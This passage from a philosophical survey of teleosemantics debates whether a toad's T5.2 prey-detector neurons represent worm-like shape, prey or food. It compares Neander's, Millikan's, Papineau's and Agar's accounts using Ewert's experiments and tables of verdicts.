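5. The firing of the T5.2 neurons therefore represents something in worm configuration, and does not represent food.

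The second step may look wrong, since toads' neurons fire much more often at food than at other things. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 200 small things move past a toad in a season, and its neurons fire at all and only the long things that move lengthwise:

| | Edible things that set off firing | Inedible things that set off firing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and moving lengthwise | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
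| All others | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Total | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Overall, the neurons fire at 90 per cent of edible things and 10 per cent of inedible ones. Within each of the first two rows, however, edibility makes no difference to the firing. Firing correlates with food only because most edible things in this environment have the right shape and movement. Making a worm inedible without changing how it looked or moved would not change the toad's response, but turning the worm sideways would. The distasteful red earthworm, which toads try to catch, is close to a natural experiment of the first kind. Neander can accept that the correlation with food is real, because her argument requires only that food as such does not cause the firing.

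The requirement that a property make a causal difference also excludes stranger candidates. Philosophers call a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before, say, 2040, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every green thing our ancestors saw was also grue. Martinez explains that on Neander's theory our visual states still represent green, because a system that responded to grue as such would have to change its pattern of response in 2040, and our visual system does not track the date.

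Nutrition helps to explain why the toad's disposition spread, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fact of this sort a "background evolutionary fact" that plays no part in fixing content. The shape of the stimulus is part of the description of what the ancestral circuit did, while the nutritional value of worms explains why this benefited the toad's ancestors. Many other facts also contributed to such benefits. For example, a frog gained little from a fly that carried a disease, but it does not seem to represent the fly as free from disease, and Neander's theory does not imply that it does.

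Feeding the toad can still be a function of the detector under this distinction. Neander's own antelope example implies that it is one, since every effect that helped the altered haemoglobin to spread counts there as part of its function. Likewise, the toad's detector has the functions of responding to a shape and helping the toad to eat. Nutrition counts as background only if response functions alone fix content, which is the fourth step. Someone who thinks the detector represents food can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, so Neander needs an independent reason for the fourth step.

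### Objections to the causal requirement

Martinez argues that the contents Neander assigns can only be as determinate as the facts about what causes what, and that these facts depend on context. In some contexts, we can properly say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and his colleagues described their finding as "a system for detecting an accessible bug". If it is true, as a causal claim, that the system responds to bugs, Neander's theory seems to allow the content "bug".

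Neander can reply that the causal claim is true but does not identify the relevant property. A bug did cause the firing, but her theory concerns which of the bug's properties the firing depended on. Collier rejects her theory but accepts this part of it. If a brown millipede sets off the neurons, they would still have fired had it been another colour or kind of animal, but not if it had lacked the worm configuration. Collier finds the same result whether we analyse causes by what would otherwise have happened or by what an intervention would change.

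Martinez also argues that the causal requirement may lead back to the retina. Neander wants to credit a toad with the discriminations that a normal toad can actually make. But if information about a worm's shape reaches the T5.2 neurons only through the pattern of light on the retina, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(shape; firing) ≤ I(light pattern; firing)

Here I is the amount of statistical information that one thing carries about another. The firing carries at least as much information about the light as about the shape. Two different objects that cast the same pattern on the retina would produce the same firing. The worm's shape may therefore seem to fail the same test as its nutritional value.

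The two cases differ, however, in a way that helps Neander. Changing the worm's shape changes the light reaching the toad's eye, which changes the firing, so shape is a cause that works through light. Changing the worm's nutritional value without changing how it looks or moves has no effect on the toad's visual system, so nutritional value is not a cause of the firing. Her argument should therefore rest on which properties cause the firing, rather than on which property the firing carries the most information about.

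Other critics say that this requirement excludes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Todd Ganson's objection that some of the visual cues from which we judge distance are statistically but not causally related to it. Neander's theory then seems unable to explain how we represent distance from those cues. This matters for the toad because shape and nutrition are also statistically related. If Neander accepted a statistical link as enough for distance, she would need another reason to exclude food.

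E. J. Green raises a problem about movement, which is part of the content Neander ascribes to the toad. When something moves across a scene, we seem to represent it as moving from one region to the next. Green argues that Neander's causal requirement implies instead that we represent an object in one region, then an object in the next. If Green is right, the toad may represent a succession of positions of an elongated thing and not its motion along its axis. Neither objection supports food as the content, but both suggest that the causal requirement must be refined before it can yield even the content Neander wants.

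### How a toad can still be mistaken

On Neander's theory, a healthy toad that snaps at a cardboard strip moving lengthwise has represented it correctly. Early writers on the frog often assumed that the content had to be "fly" or "food", because they thought the frog could otherwise never be wrong. Neander finds error in other cases, above all in animals with brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with a damaged thalamus that try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

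After a pretectal lesion, a toad's T5.2 neurons fire strongly at a bar moving sideways (the antiworm configuration). The lesion has changed what the neurons respond to, but not what natural selection favoured in the toad's ancestors, so the circuit keeps its function and the content of the firing stays the same. The toad therefore mistakenly represents the bar as moving lengthwise.

Neander gives a variant for which the two theories imply opposite verdicts. Someone moves a stunned cricket sideways past a toad with brain damage, and the toad's neurons fire. The cricket is food, so the toad is right if the firing means "food" and wrong if it means "worm-like". When a healthy toad's neurons fire at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, the toad is wrong if the firing means "food" and right if it means "worm-like". Neander therefore has to say that a damaged toad may catch a meal by mistake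 and that a healthy one may bite cardboard without making any perceptual mistake.

Neander's verdict on the lesioned toad sounds less odd to someone trying to find out how toads see than to someone who thinks a perceptual mistake is a failure to get fed. The toad is still impaired when it gets the cricket, and Ewert took the impairment as evidence that pretectal inhibition normally enables toads to distinguish the configurations. The verdict fits how neuroscientists work. Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* that they regularly infer how a healthy visual system works from such deficits, and that in doing so they rely on the ideas of malfunction and of representations that can be wrong.

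Errors in healthy toads are harder to find. Collier, drawing on Ewert's later work, reports that normal T5.2 neurons respond well to squares up to 43 per cent as wide as the toad's snout, as well as to elongated things moving lengthwise. If natural selection favoured the response to small squares too, "elongated" is too narrow and the content has to include them. But the toad makes a mistake whenever it hunts a small square if that response is only a by-product. Neander describes the content as rough, and we cannot tell from the experiments which history is true.

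A toad that learns to hunt the hand that feeds it raises a further difficulty. If Ewert is right, learning weakens the pretectal inhibition, so the same neurons respond to a large object that would not normally activate them. Judged by their evolved function, they misrepresent the hand every time it feeds the toad. Some teleosemanticists allow learning to create new functions, in which case the content might change as the toad learns. Neander is open-minded about the exact account of functions, so her theory could perhaps allow this too, but she would then have to say when a learned change in what activates a neuron is a new function and when it is a malfunction.

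### The argument from the science of vision

Neander's independent reason for tying content to the worm configuration is that scientists need that content to explain how a toad sees. In *A Mark of the Mental* she asks what contents it makes sense to ascribe within the information-processing approach to perception, in which researchers explain vision as a series of steps that extract information about the world from retinal images. Mendelovici and Bourget identify two principles in her argument. The first is that a perceptual representation must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the second is that visual content must be something that later processing can extract from the retina.

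Neander also appeals to a "golden rule" of this approach, that a visual system must represent an object's visible features before it can represent invisible ones, such as its power to nourish. The content "food" would break this rule if no earlier state in the toad represented the object's shape and motion, because the toad would go straight from retinal signals to representing an invisible property.

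In Ewert's circuit, for example, a T5.2 neuron distinguishes the two configurations by combining excitation and inhibition that depend on an object's extent along and across its path. A neuroscientist explains how the neuron does this without referring to whether the object is edible.

Ecologists and evolutionary biologists also explain things about toads in terms of prey and food, but Neander argues that their explanations do not require the toad to represent anything as prey or as food. The toad doesn't need the concept of prey for an ecologist to use it in describing what the toad eats. A biologist can explain how toads get enough to eat by saying that they recognise a certain configuration, that nourishing animals in their habitat often have it, and that recognising it sets off hunting. Neander argues that the choice of content matters only when we are explaining the toad's cognitive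 capacities, such as its vision.

Neander accepts that the same neurons may be involved in several capacities, which makes the content more complicated. T5.2 neurons in different places respond to different parts of the visual field, so their firing also represents roughly where the object is. Because the firing helps to start the toad's turn, it may also contain an instruction to turn. The whole content would then be something like "worm-like motion there; turn that way". The parts can fail separately, as when a toad is right about the object but wrong about its position, or is right about both but turns badly. Neander says these additions do not compete with the original content because, unlike "food", they do not add a second standard for whether the toad has classified the object correctly.

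### Ewert's words and Dennett's explanation of them

Neander claims support from neuroethologists, who she says are "finely attuned to what does and does not work in that context". But Ewert, the leading neuroethologist of the toad, interpreted the firing differently, which is awkward for her. In a 1987 article he glossed it as "stimulus recognized as prey".

Dennett's commentary on that article, *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987), explains how the gloss works. Ewert assigned a meaning to the firing of each type of neuron and showed how combinations of them lead to actions. When T5.2 neurons signal prey at some angle from the centre of view and T4 neurons signal movement in the visual field, the toad turns. When another group of T5.2 neurons signals prey and T1.2 neurons signal that something is close, the toad fixates the prey.

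Dennett argues that Ewert arrived at these meanings by asking what each type of firing contributes to the toad's ongoing control of its own behaviour, and described that contribution in terms of what matters to the toad. Ewert had found no language in the toad's brain to translate. Measurements of how reliably the neurons respond to shape and motion set at most the outer limits of what the firing could mean. Ewert went beyond those measurements on pragmatic grounds, partly because of what the firing normally leads the toad to do.

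Dennett also denies that anything inside the toad reads the signals. The "middletoad" of his title is an imaginary inner self that would receive a message about prey, understand it and decide to snap. The toad does not need one, because evolution has already wired the firing to the appropriate actions. We can therefore ascribe a meaning to the firing only by considering the whole toad, and "prey" is then a reasonable choice.

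Dennett's explanation partly supports Neander. He agrees that the neurons' response properties do not by themselves yield the meaning "prey", and that Ewert chose the word by looking at what happens after the neurons fire. Ewert gave the T4 and T1.2 neurons the meanings movement and closeness, which concern how an object moves and where it is, and he used "prey" where the circuit connects with hunting. Neander could say that the word summarises the neurons' role in behaviour and was not meant to describe what the visual system extracts from the image.

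Dennett, however, also thinks that we can get nothing more objective than a useful gloss, and Neander disagrees. In her 2015 paper, she argues against content pragmatism, the view that contents are not real but that ascribing them is useful for some explanatory aims. She objects that a scientist's aim is itself a mental state with content, since it is an aim to explain vision and not, for example, how geese fly. A pragmatist who explains all content by such aims therefore leaves the content of the aims unexplained.

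The objection works against a pragmatist theory of all content, but it has less force against a theory about toads. Frances Egan, whose views prompted Neander's paper, replied in the discussion of Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that her account covered only the contents that cognitive scientists ascribe. She holds that the capacity a scientist wants to explain mainly determines the content, so a theorist of vision will ascribe visual contents. Egan and Neander may therefore agree about which content belongs in an account of toad vision and still disagree about whether it is a fact about the toad. In the same discussion, Neander granted that her paper gave no real argument against the possibility that different successful methods will always support different contents for the same state. She then sketched one, arguing that a person's thought about a rabbit is about a rabbit as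 such, and that in the long run the contents cognitive scientists ascribe should correspond to the contents of people's thoughts. She allowed that this may leave some indeterminacy at the lower levels of processing, where the toad's T5.2 neurons seem to belong.

### What a circuit computes and what the computation is for

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation in 1982. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why its way of responding suits that problem. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, and the implementational level concerns how physical parts carry out that procedure. For the toad, the problem is catching prey, the procedure compares an object's extent along its path with its extent across it, and the parts are neurons.

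Collier uses this distinction against Neander. The content "worm configuration" explains the procedure, but only "prey" explains what it is for, and a complete science of the toad needs both explanations. Like Carolyn Price, Collier thinks content should explain why an animal's behaviour is appropriate. If you look at a barometer and pick up an umbrella, I explain your action by saying you expect rain. The needle's position alone does not explain it. Collier argues that an object's shape likewise cannot fully explain why a toad hunts it. He concludes that the firing has both contents.

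Neander's point about the ecologist suggests the reply that a system can serve a purpose without representing it. A shopkeeper may use a calculator to work out tax, but the calculator's states stand for numbers, not tax. We can likewise say that the toad's circuit exists because it helps toads catch prey, and explain at Marr's computational level why it responds as it does, without adding "prey" to the content of its states. Ewert's 2004 wording, which Collier quotes, fits this reply rather well. He wrote that prey is "implicit in structures of shared spatiotemporal features", whereas he took the configuration itself to be explicitly represented.

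The barometer example also differs from the toad's case because someone who learns that the barometer is broken stops expecting rain and leaves her umbrella behind. This shows that her expectation is distinct from her perception of the needle. A toad's hunting shows no comparable separation. When a toad sees an unfamiliar cardboard strip in worm configuration, the shape predicts that it will hunt, and the absence of food does not stop it. Toads are built like this because such shapes were usually edible in the past, but that explanation does not require the toad to represent food as well as shape.

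This makes Neander's argument from science persuasive for explanations of how the toad classifies what it sees, but it is weaker as an argument about what content is in general. Mendelovici and Bourget object that even if cognitive scientists refer to functions of carrying information, it does not follow that such functions are enough to make a state about something, or that nothing else can. They add that Neander begins her book with familiar experiences, such as tasting coffee, but argues mostly from unconscious states that scientists posit in the brain.

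### Properties that no ancestor met

Fabian Hundertmark objects to Neander's first step. If a system can only have the function of responding to what its ancestors responded to, it is hard to see how an animal could perceive a property that none of its ancestors met. Yet people and other animals do seem able to perceive new properties. A toad can respond to a bar whose exact length no ancestor encountered, and a person can see a shade of blue that no one has seen before.

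The objection is mild if the toad's neurons represent only that something falls within a broad class of worm-like things, because the new bar belongs to an existing class. It is more serious for states that represent degrees, such as exact colours or speeds. Neander answers that natural selection can favour a whole system of representations in which similarities between states match similarities in the world. If a new shade of blue lies between two familiar ones, the state it produces should lie between the states they produce, and this position gives it its content.

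Mendelovici and Bourget show why similarity may not be enough to determine what a state represents. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Given its history, S1 represents no acceleration, S2 an acceleration of up to 1 m/s², and S5 one of more than 5 m/s². S3 and S4 never occurred while natural selection was shaping the system. The order of the states suggests that S3 and S4 share the range from 1 to 5 m/s², but leaves open where to divide it. S3 could represent 1 to 2 and S4 2 to 5, or the boundary could lie at 3. Both assignments preserve the order, and Neander allows distances between representations to distort distances between the things they represent, so the system's history doesn't determine which assignment is correct.

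Hundertmark also rejects Neander's answer, as well as one based on Millikan's work that picks the simplest rule connecting states to the world. He proposes that functions are manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. A disposition can cover cases that have not yet arisen. For example, a glass can be disposed to break under a blow that no glass has ever received. If the acceleration system would enter S3 at 2 m/s², that disposition could help determine what S3 represents, even though no ancestor accelerated at that rate.

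This proposal would change how Neander's theory handles new stimuli, but the toad's detector firing would still not represent food. Toads inherited a disposition to respond to certain moving shapes, including ones they have never encountered, and that disposition is not sensitive to whether the moving object is nutritious.

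## Why do Millikan and others say that the toad represents food?

Neander's argument relies on the premise that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Ruth Millikan rejects this premise and argues that the content of the toad's neural firing depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. The firing makes the toad snap, and snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when it got them food. Millikan concludes that a frog's prey detector represents frog food, and the same reasoning implies that the toad's T5.2 firing represents toad food.

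### How the theory gets from snapping to food

Signals between animals are the simplest cases for Millikan's theory. In one of her examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a beaver splashes its tail on the water and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The splashing beaver is the producer of the signal, and the diving beavers are its consumers. Diving benefits them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger.

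Inside a single toad, the visual system produces the firing, and the consumer is the mechanism that makes the toad turn and snap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the content for the frog, and the derivation for the toad runs the same way:

1. Find the consumer's function. Mechanisms for catching prey spread among ancestral toads because they provided food, so their function is to provide food.
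2. Explain how these mechanisms provided food on the occasions when they succeeded. The neurons fired, the toad snapped at a certain place, and there was food at that place. Millikan calls this the Normal explanation, with a capital N.
3. Find what the firing had to correspond to for the snap to succeed in this way. This is the Normal condition, and here it is the presence of food.
4. The Normal condition is the content. When the neurons fire for a certain place at a certain time, they represent that there is food at that place and time.

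The third step does not depend on the worm configuration. If the neurons had fired at something edible with a different shape, the snap would still have fed the toad, but a snap at something worm-shaped and inedible would not have.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a general formula for theories of this kind. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. For the toad, B is snapping and E is getting food, so C is that there is food where the toad snaps.

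A Normal condition can be rare. Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, whose alarm call for eagles makes other monkeys look up. Suppose only 4 of every 100 eagle calls follow the sighting of an eagle, looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and failing to notice an eagle lowers it by 200. A monkey that looks up at all 100 calls loses 100 units but avoids losing 800. Because of the 4 eagles, natural selection would favour monkeys that respond to the call. The call therefore means "eagle", even though 96 per cent of the calls are false. Likewise, the firing of the toad's prey detector could mean "food" even if most of the things that set it off were inedible.

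For a snap to succeed, the toad needed oxygen and roughly normal gravity as well as food, but its neurons do not seem to represent oxygen or gravity. Several interpreters of Millikan answer that the content includes only conditions specific to the firing, meaning conditions that the toad does not need, and that do not normally hold, when the neurons are silent. This excludes oxygen, which is present whether or not the neurons fire.

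The formula gives a reason not to count the light that prey reflects as a Normal condition, even though toads in the past caught prey only when that light reached their eyes. Once the neurons have fired, the snap needs only the food to succeed. If an electrode made the neurons fire just as a worm crawled into the right place in the dark, the toad would still eat. The reason is weaker if performing a function "in the Normal way" has to include how the firing came about.

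### Papineau and the prey-catching system

The derivation depends on which mechanism counts as the consumer. The toad's digestive system also benefits from the firing, as does the circulatory system that distributes the nutrients. Papineau illustrates the difficulty with a series of effects: a frog catches an insect, the insect reaches its stomach, nutrients enter its blood, and the frog survives and reproduces. If the content is whatever the signal must correspond to for the benefit to follow, it could be "flying insect", "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or "reproduction enhancer".

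Papineau uses people's desires to determine what their beliefs represent. If I go to the fridge because I want food, my belief represents that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would ensure that going there satisfies my desire. But frogs do not seem to have desires that draw on a common stock of information. One channel of sensory information guides a frog's hunting, another helps it avoid obstacles and a third makes it jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one ability without the others. In 2003 Papineau concluded that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate.

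By 2016 he had changed his mind, because of an idea he took from Neander's 1995 paper. Although a heart helps an animal survive, its *specific* function is to pump blood. If the lungs fail, the blood carries too little oxygen, but the heart is still performing that function. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where we first treat it as a single part. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, since the system has not malfunctioned if the frog then fails to swallow or digest them.

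Papineau also has to explain why the signal belongs to the prey-catching system and not to some larger system for filling the stomach. We can divide the larger system into a part that catches prey and a part that swallows it, and we don't need to mention the signal to do so. We need the signal only to explain how the catching part works, so its content is the condition under which snapping secures a flying insect. Toads eat worms, crickets and millipedes, so the equivalent content for a toad's signal is closer to "prey" than to "food".

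The notion of a specific function gives a reason to stop at catching and not go on to digestion, but it less clearly supports "prey" over "worm-like thing". If the catching system is not at fault when the stomach fails, it may not be at fault when it has caught cardboard either. Neander used the same notion in 1995 to argue that the frog represents a small black thing. Papineau traces her conclusion to an assumption he rejects, that an unhelpful environment cannot make a healthy animal's traits malfunction.

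He can support this with his own example. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most never do, usually without anything being wrong with them. Likewise, a healthy catching system can fail to catch prey because there is only cardboard to catch. So "catching prey" is a possible description of the system's end, but so is "catching worm-like things", since a healthy system can also miss those. Only prey made the catching worthwhile, which supports "prey" but also supports "nutrient source".

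### Infected flies and nearby crows

Hall argued in 1990 that snapping at even a real fly may not help a frog, because the fly may be infected or a crow may be standing nearby. If the content of the frog's representation includes everything that had to be true for a snap to help, the frog seems to represent something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

Neander made the same objection using hoverflies. Millikan says that the male's mate detector represents female hoverflies. But mating helped to spread the detector only if the female was fertile and survived long enough to reproduce, so Millikan's method seems to give the content "fertile female that will not be eaten soon". Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, raises the same problem for vervet monkeys. Running up a tree doesn't help a monkey if the leopard below has just eaten, so the leopard call would mean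 something like "carnivore that is hungry or has cubs to feed".

Millikan answers by appealing to the producer, which here is the visual system. The frog's state could have such a specific content only if the visual system had the function of producing states that correspond to a condition that specific. It could have that function only if it were sensitive to signs of the condition, such as a feature of the retinal image that carried information about infection. Millikan says there are no such signs. She has also long denied that only the consumer matters to content on her theory, and she says more about the producer in her later work.

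Martinez objected in 2013, and Withrington agrees, that the required correlations do exist. The earlier example with invented numbers shows why: 100 of the 200 passing things are edible, as are 90 of the 100 that make the neurons fire. Suppose that one in ten edible things carries a disease, whatever its shape. Then 90 of the 200 things are healthy food, as are 81 of the 100 that make the neurons fire:

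P(healthy food) = 90/200 = 0.45

P(healthy food | firing) = 81/100 = 0.81

The firing makes healthy food 1.8 times as likely. It also makes food in general 1.8 times as likely, since 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.5. If a visual system is sensitive to whatever its states correlate with, the toad's is just as sensitive to healthy food as to food in general.

Millikan could reply that the firing is evidence of healthy food only because it is evidence of food. Once we know that something is edible, the fact that it made the neurons fire is no further evidence about whether it is infected, which is a good reason to leave infection out of the content. But in the example, the neurons fire at all things that are long and moving lengthwise, and at nothing else. So once we know that something is long and moving lengthwise, the firing is no further evidence about whether it is edible. The same test therefore removes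 food from the content and leaves the worm configuration, as Neander's causal requirement does.

Papineau's version handles Hall's examples better. If the system's end is only to catch an insect, the frog achieves it even if the fly is infected or a crow eats the frog a moment later. But this works because the content no longer includes whether the insect is good for the frog.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan accepts that what natural selection has selected for is often indeterminate or vague. She holds that these indeterminacies are local and that most contents are determinate within fairly narrow limits. That may excuse her change from "edible bug" in 1990 to "frog food" in 1991. But it does not explain why she accepts "frog food" and rejects "fertile female", and Withrington asks what grounds she has for treating the two differently.

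### The kimu and the snorf

Millikan's reply to Hall makes content depend partly on what the producer is sensitive to. Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu tests how much weight she gives that sensitivity. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu that inherit the mechanism like being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the sunrise or some red flowers. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads solely because the climbers avoid the snorf.

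Pietroski thinks that B represents red. Millikan's theory implies that it represents a place free of snorf, because climbing helped the kimu only when it took them away from the snorf, their predators. Pietroski argues that this interpretation does not fit the kimu's behaviour. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the crowd. Modern kimu may never have seen a snorf and may be unable to recognise one.

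Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf in a certain direction. She distinguishes the properties that a state represents from the properties that cause it. She suggests that a tortoise can think that there is chow in a certain direction, even though being nutritious is invisible and so cannot cause a perceptual state. This example assumes that simple perceptual states can represent such properties, which Pietroski denies. But it raises a fair question for causal theories, which have to explain how any animal comes to represent more than how things appear.

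Carolyn Price defended Millikan's verdict in 2001 with a different argument. She thinks we ascribe content to show why an animal's behaviour is appropriate. Wanting to avoid snorfs is a better reason for a kimu to climb a hill than wanting to see red. Price also concludes that frogs represent "nutritious objects", because only the chemical make-up of flies makes them worth catching.

One reply to Price is that people climb hills to watch the sunrise, so wanting to see something red may be reason enough to climb. Another is that the content "free of snorf" makes it hard to understand why a kimu would walk up to a red flag among snorf, except by saying that the kimu cannot represent snorf correctly. A third is that, although we usually explain what people do by giving their reasons, cognitive scientists may ascribe content for another purpose, such as explaining how an animal tells one thing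 from another.

The toad's behavior gives a further reason to doubt that this kind of explanation accounts for much. If the toad represents food, it has a good reason to snap at a worm, but Ewert found that a toad still snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth after an experimenter has removed the object it was looking at. An explanation of the whole sequence has to mention how the toad's nervous system links one movement to the next, whatever the toad represents.

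Papineau seems to have the best answer to Pietroski. He thinks the story is persuasive because we imagine the kimu have more complex minds than the story gives them. If their visual system guided many kinds of behaviour, such as finding apples and avoiding blood, the content of B would have to suit all of them, and it might well be "red". But if B only makes the kimu climb away from danger, it is less strange to say that B represents the absence of danger.

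On Papineau's view, content depends on how many uses an animal has for a state. T5.2 firing contributes to turning, fixating and snapping, which are all parts of hunting, so the toad resembles the simpler kimu in this respect. That makes it less odd to say that the toad represents "food" or "prey" than to say the same of a person who sees a worm, since the person can use that perception to bait a hook or to step over the worm. But the simple kimu can't tell places with snorf from places without them, and toads can't tell nutritious worms from harmless but worthless imitations. Papineau therefore makes the claim that the toad represents food less surprising, but he gives no reason to accept it to someone who thinks content depends on what an animal can discriminate.

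Withrington argues that real animals resemble the kimu. Some avoid predators by living where there happen to be few, and ethologists explicitly deny that these animals recognise predators or their absence. Spix's disc-winged bats, which roost in tubular leaves, call from inside a suitable leaf to guide group members to it. The roost protects the bats from predators, but the researchers who study the calls say that the calls convey the roost's location. In both cases, protection from predators explains why the behaviour evolved, but the biologists do not include it in what the animal recognises or signals.

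### Schulte's test and the word "prey"

In "How Frogs See the World" (2012), Peter Schulte proposed testing theories of content against science instead of intuitions. A theory passes if it ascribes the contents that our best explanations of animal behaviour need. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test in the frog's case. The content "frog food" leaves out that the object is small, dark and moving, which scientists need to explain what the frog snaps at. It also includes nutritional value, which that explanation does not need.

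Ewert's cardboard bars are a similar example. A toad hunts a bar moving lengthwise but not one moving crosswise. Neither bar is food, so an explanation of the difference has to mention how each bar is moving. Saying that the toad represents only the first bar as food does not help until we know what makes it do so.

Millikan returned to the example in "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (2024). One can reply to Schulte with the distinction she had already drawn in discussing the kimu. The bar's shape and movement cause the firing, so a scientist can use them to explain what the toad hunts without saying that the firing represents them. But Schulte can reply in the same way, since Neander had already made this point about ecologists who explain what toads do in terms of food. A property can therefore appear in a good explanation without being part of the content.

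Schulte also relies on what Neander calls the "golden rule", that vision represents visible features before invisible ones. Millikan's theory seems to break this rule.

Papineau's treatment of perception suggests how a defender of consumer theories could respond. Some visual mechanisms detect the edges of objects, and others use the results to build representations of whole objects. The early states represent edges because the later mechanisms treat them in ways appropriate to edges. In the toad, the T5.2 neurons consume signals from the T5.1 and TH3 neurons. A consumer theory could therefore say that T5.1 firing represents how far an object extends along its path and that TH3 firing represents how far the object extends across that path. The T5.2 neurons would then use these representations of surface features to represent food.

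This would satisfy the letter of the rule. However, the worm configuration is a relation between the two extents, and in Ewert's circuit excitation and inhibition combine in the T5.2 neurons to detect it. If the firing of these neurons represents only food, the circuit computes the configuration without any state representing it. Neander would regard that as a gap in the explanation of how toads see. Millikan could accept it, since on her theory a state need not represent what a circuit computes to produce it. A theorist who finds this unsatisfying could include both properties in the content, as Nicholas Agar does.

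Withrington uses Schulte's method but concludes that frogs recognise things as prey. He developed the argument in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) and applies it to animal signals in his later paper. Neander relied on Ewert's work, and Schulte on David Ingle's studies of frogs. Withrington points out that both biologists said they were studying the recognition of prey. Ingle wrote in 1976 about the mechanisms "by which food is recognized", but immediately explained that he meant how frogs discriminate appropriate prey. According to Withrington, a frog recognises something as prey by its small size and movement. He also thinks Millikan is wrong, because he knows of no ethologist who says that frogs or toads recognise nutritional value.

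This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites ethologists as saying that toads recognise only a moving shape, but it is less persuasive as an argument for the content "prey". Biologists may call a capacity "prey recognition" because of what it usually enables an animal to catch, just as Dennett argued that Ewert chose the word partly because of what the firing leads the toad to do. Withrington takes the word as evidence of a real content that a theory has to explain. To support this, he has to show that the biologists' explanations would lose something if stated in Neander's terms.

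### What each theory says about particular snaps

The table compares three proposed contents. Neander proposes "worm-configured thing", Millikan and Price propose "food", and Withrington proposes "prey", which is close to Papineau's proposal. Here "food" means something that a toad can eat and benefit from, and "prey" means an animal of a kind that toads normally eat. The strip of meat is a variation on an observation by Lettvin's group that a piece of dangled meat can fool a frog.

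| What the toad's neurons fire at | "Worm-configured thing" | "Prey" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthworm crawling past | correct | correct | correct |
| A distasteful red earthworm crawling past | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| A cardboard strip moved lengthwise | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| A strip of fresh meat moved lengthwise | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A cardboard strip moved crosswise, after a pretectal lesion | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

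On all the theories, the firing is correct for the ordinary earthworm and mistaken for the crosswise strip. The theories differ on the red worm and the lengthwise strip, where a healthy toad responds to the usual configuration but gets nothing worth eating. "Prey" and "food" give different verdicts only on the meat, which would feed the toad but is not an animal. The verdict on the red worm also depends on how "food" is defined. If it meant anything with nutritional value, a worm that tastes bad but could nourish a toad would count as food.

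Everyone in this debate expects the toad to snap in all five cases and can accept Ewert's account of why its neurons fire. More experiments with cardboard would not decide between the theories unless they changed our view of what natural selection favoured or of how the toad uses the firing.

Neander and Millikan also agree that the firing does more than describe. Neander allows that it may include an instruction to turn, and Millikan holds that simple animal signals, which she calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, both describe a situation and direct a response to it. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga calls this view a main tenet of current teleosemantic theories, but argues that combining it with their other tenets undermines one of the main reasons for holding it.

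Neander's and Millikan's theories may imply the same verdict for different reasons. On both, the toad with the lesion is mistaken about the crosswise strip, but on Neander's this is because nothing in front of it is moving lengthwise, and on Millikan's it is because there is nothing to eat. If Neander's stunned cricket replaced the strip, the firing would be correct only on Millikan's theory.

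## Could the toad represent both, or nothing determinate?

Neander and Millikan each give the toad's firing a single content, which leaves out either the food or the shape. Other philosophers want to keep both, to find a content that connects them, or to deny that there is one right answer. It is easy to confuse three of the claims that result:

- **Two contents.** The firing has the content "worm-configured thing" and also the content "food", each with its own condition for being correct.
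- **One combined content.** The firing has the single content "worm-configured food", which is correct only if the object is both.
- **No fact of the matter.** Nothing settles whether the content is "worm-configured thing" or "food".

The table shows how the claims differ. Its last column applies a rule that many philosophers use for vague words. Under this rule, the firing is correct if every candidate content makes it correct, mistaken if every candidate makes it mistaken, and unsettled otherwise.

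| What sets off the firing | Two contents | One combined content | No fact of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary earthworm | correct about shape and food | correct | correct |
| A cardboard strip moved lengthwise | correct about shape, mistaken about food | mistaken | unsettled |
| A stunned cricket moved sideways, after a pretectal lesion | mistaken about shape, correct about food | mistaken | unsettled |
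| An electrode, with nothing in view | mistaken about shape and food | mistaken | mistaken |

### Small, dark, moving food

Nicholas Agar argued in "What Do Frogs Really Believe?" (1993) that the detector's content combines all the properties that explain why natural selection favoured it. The look of the prey and its nutrition both helped the detector to spread, so on his view the frog represents small, dark, moving food.

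The equivalent for the toad is "worm-configured food". A healthy toad's neurons fire mainly at things with roughly the right configuration, so for a healthy toad this content is true in almost the same cases as "food" alone. The reference to configuration matters mostly when something has gone wrong, as when a toad with a lesion catches the sideways cricket. Agar can agree with Neander that this toad has misperceived the cricket, and with Millikan that a healthy toad is mistaken about cardboard. But on the combined content both snaps count as errors, although the toad's visual system worked properly in only one of them.

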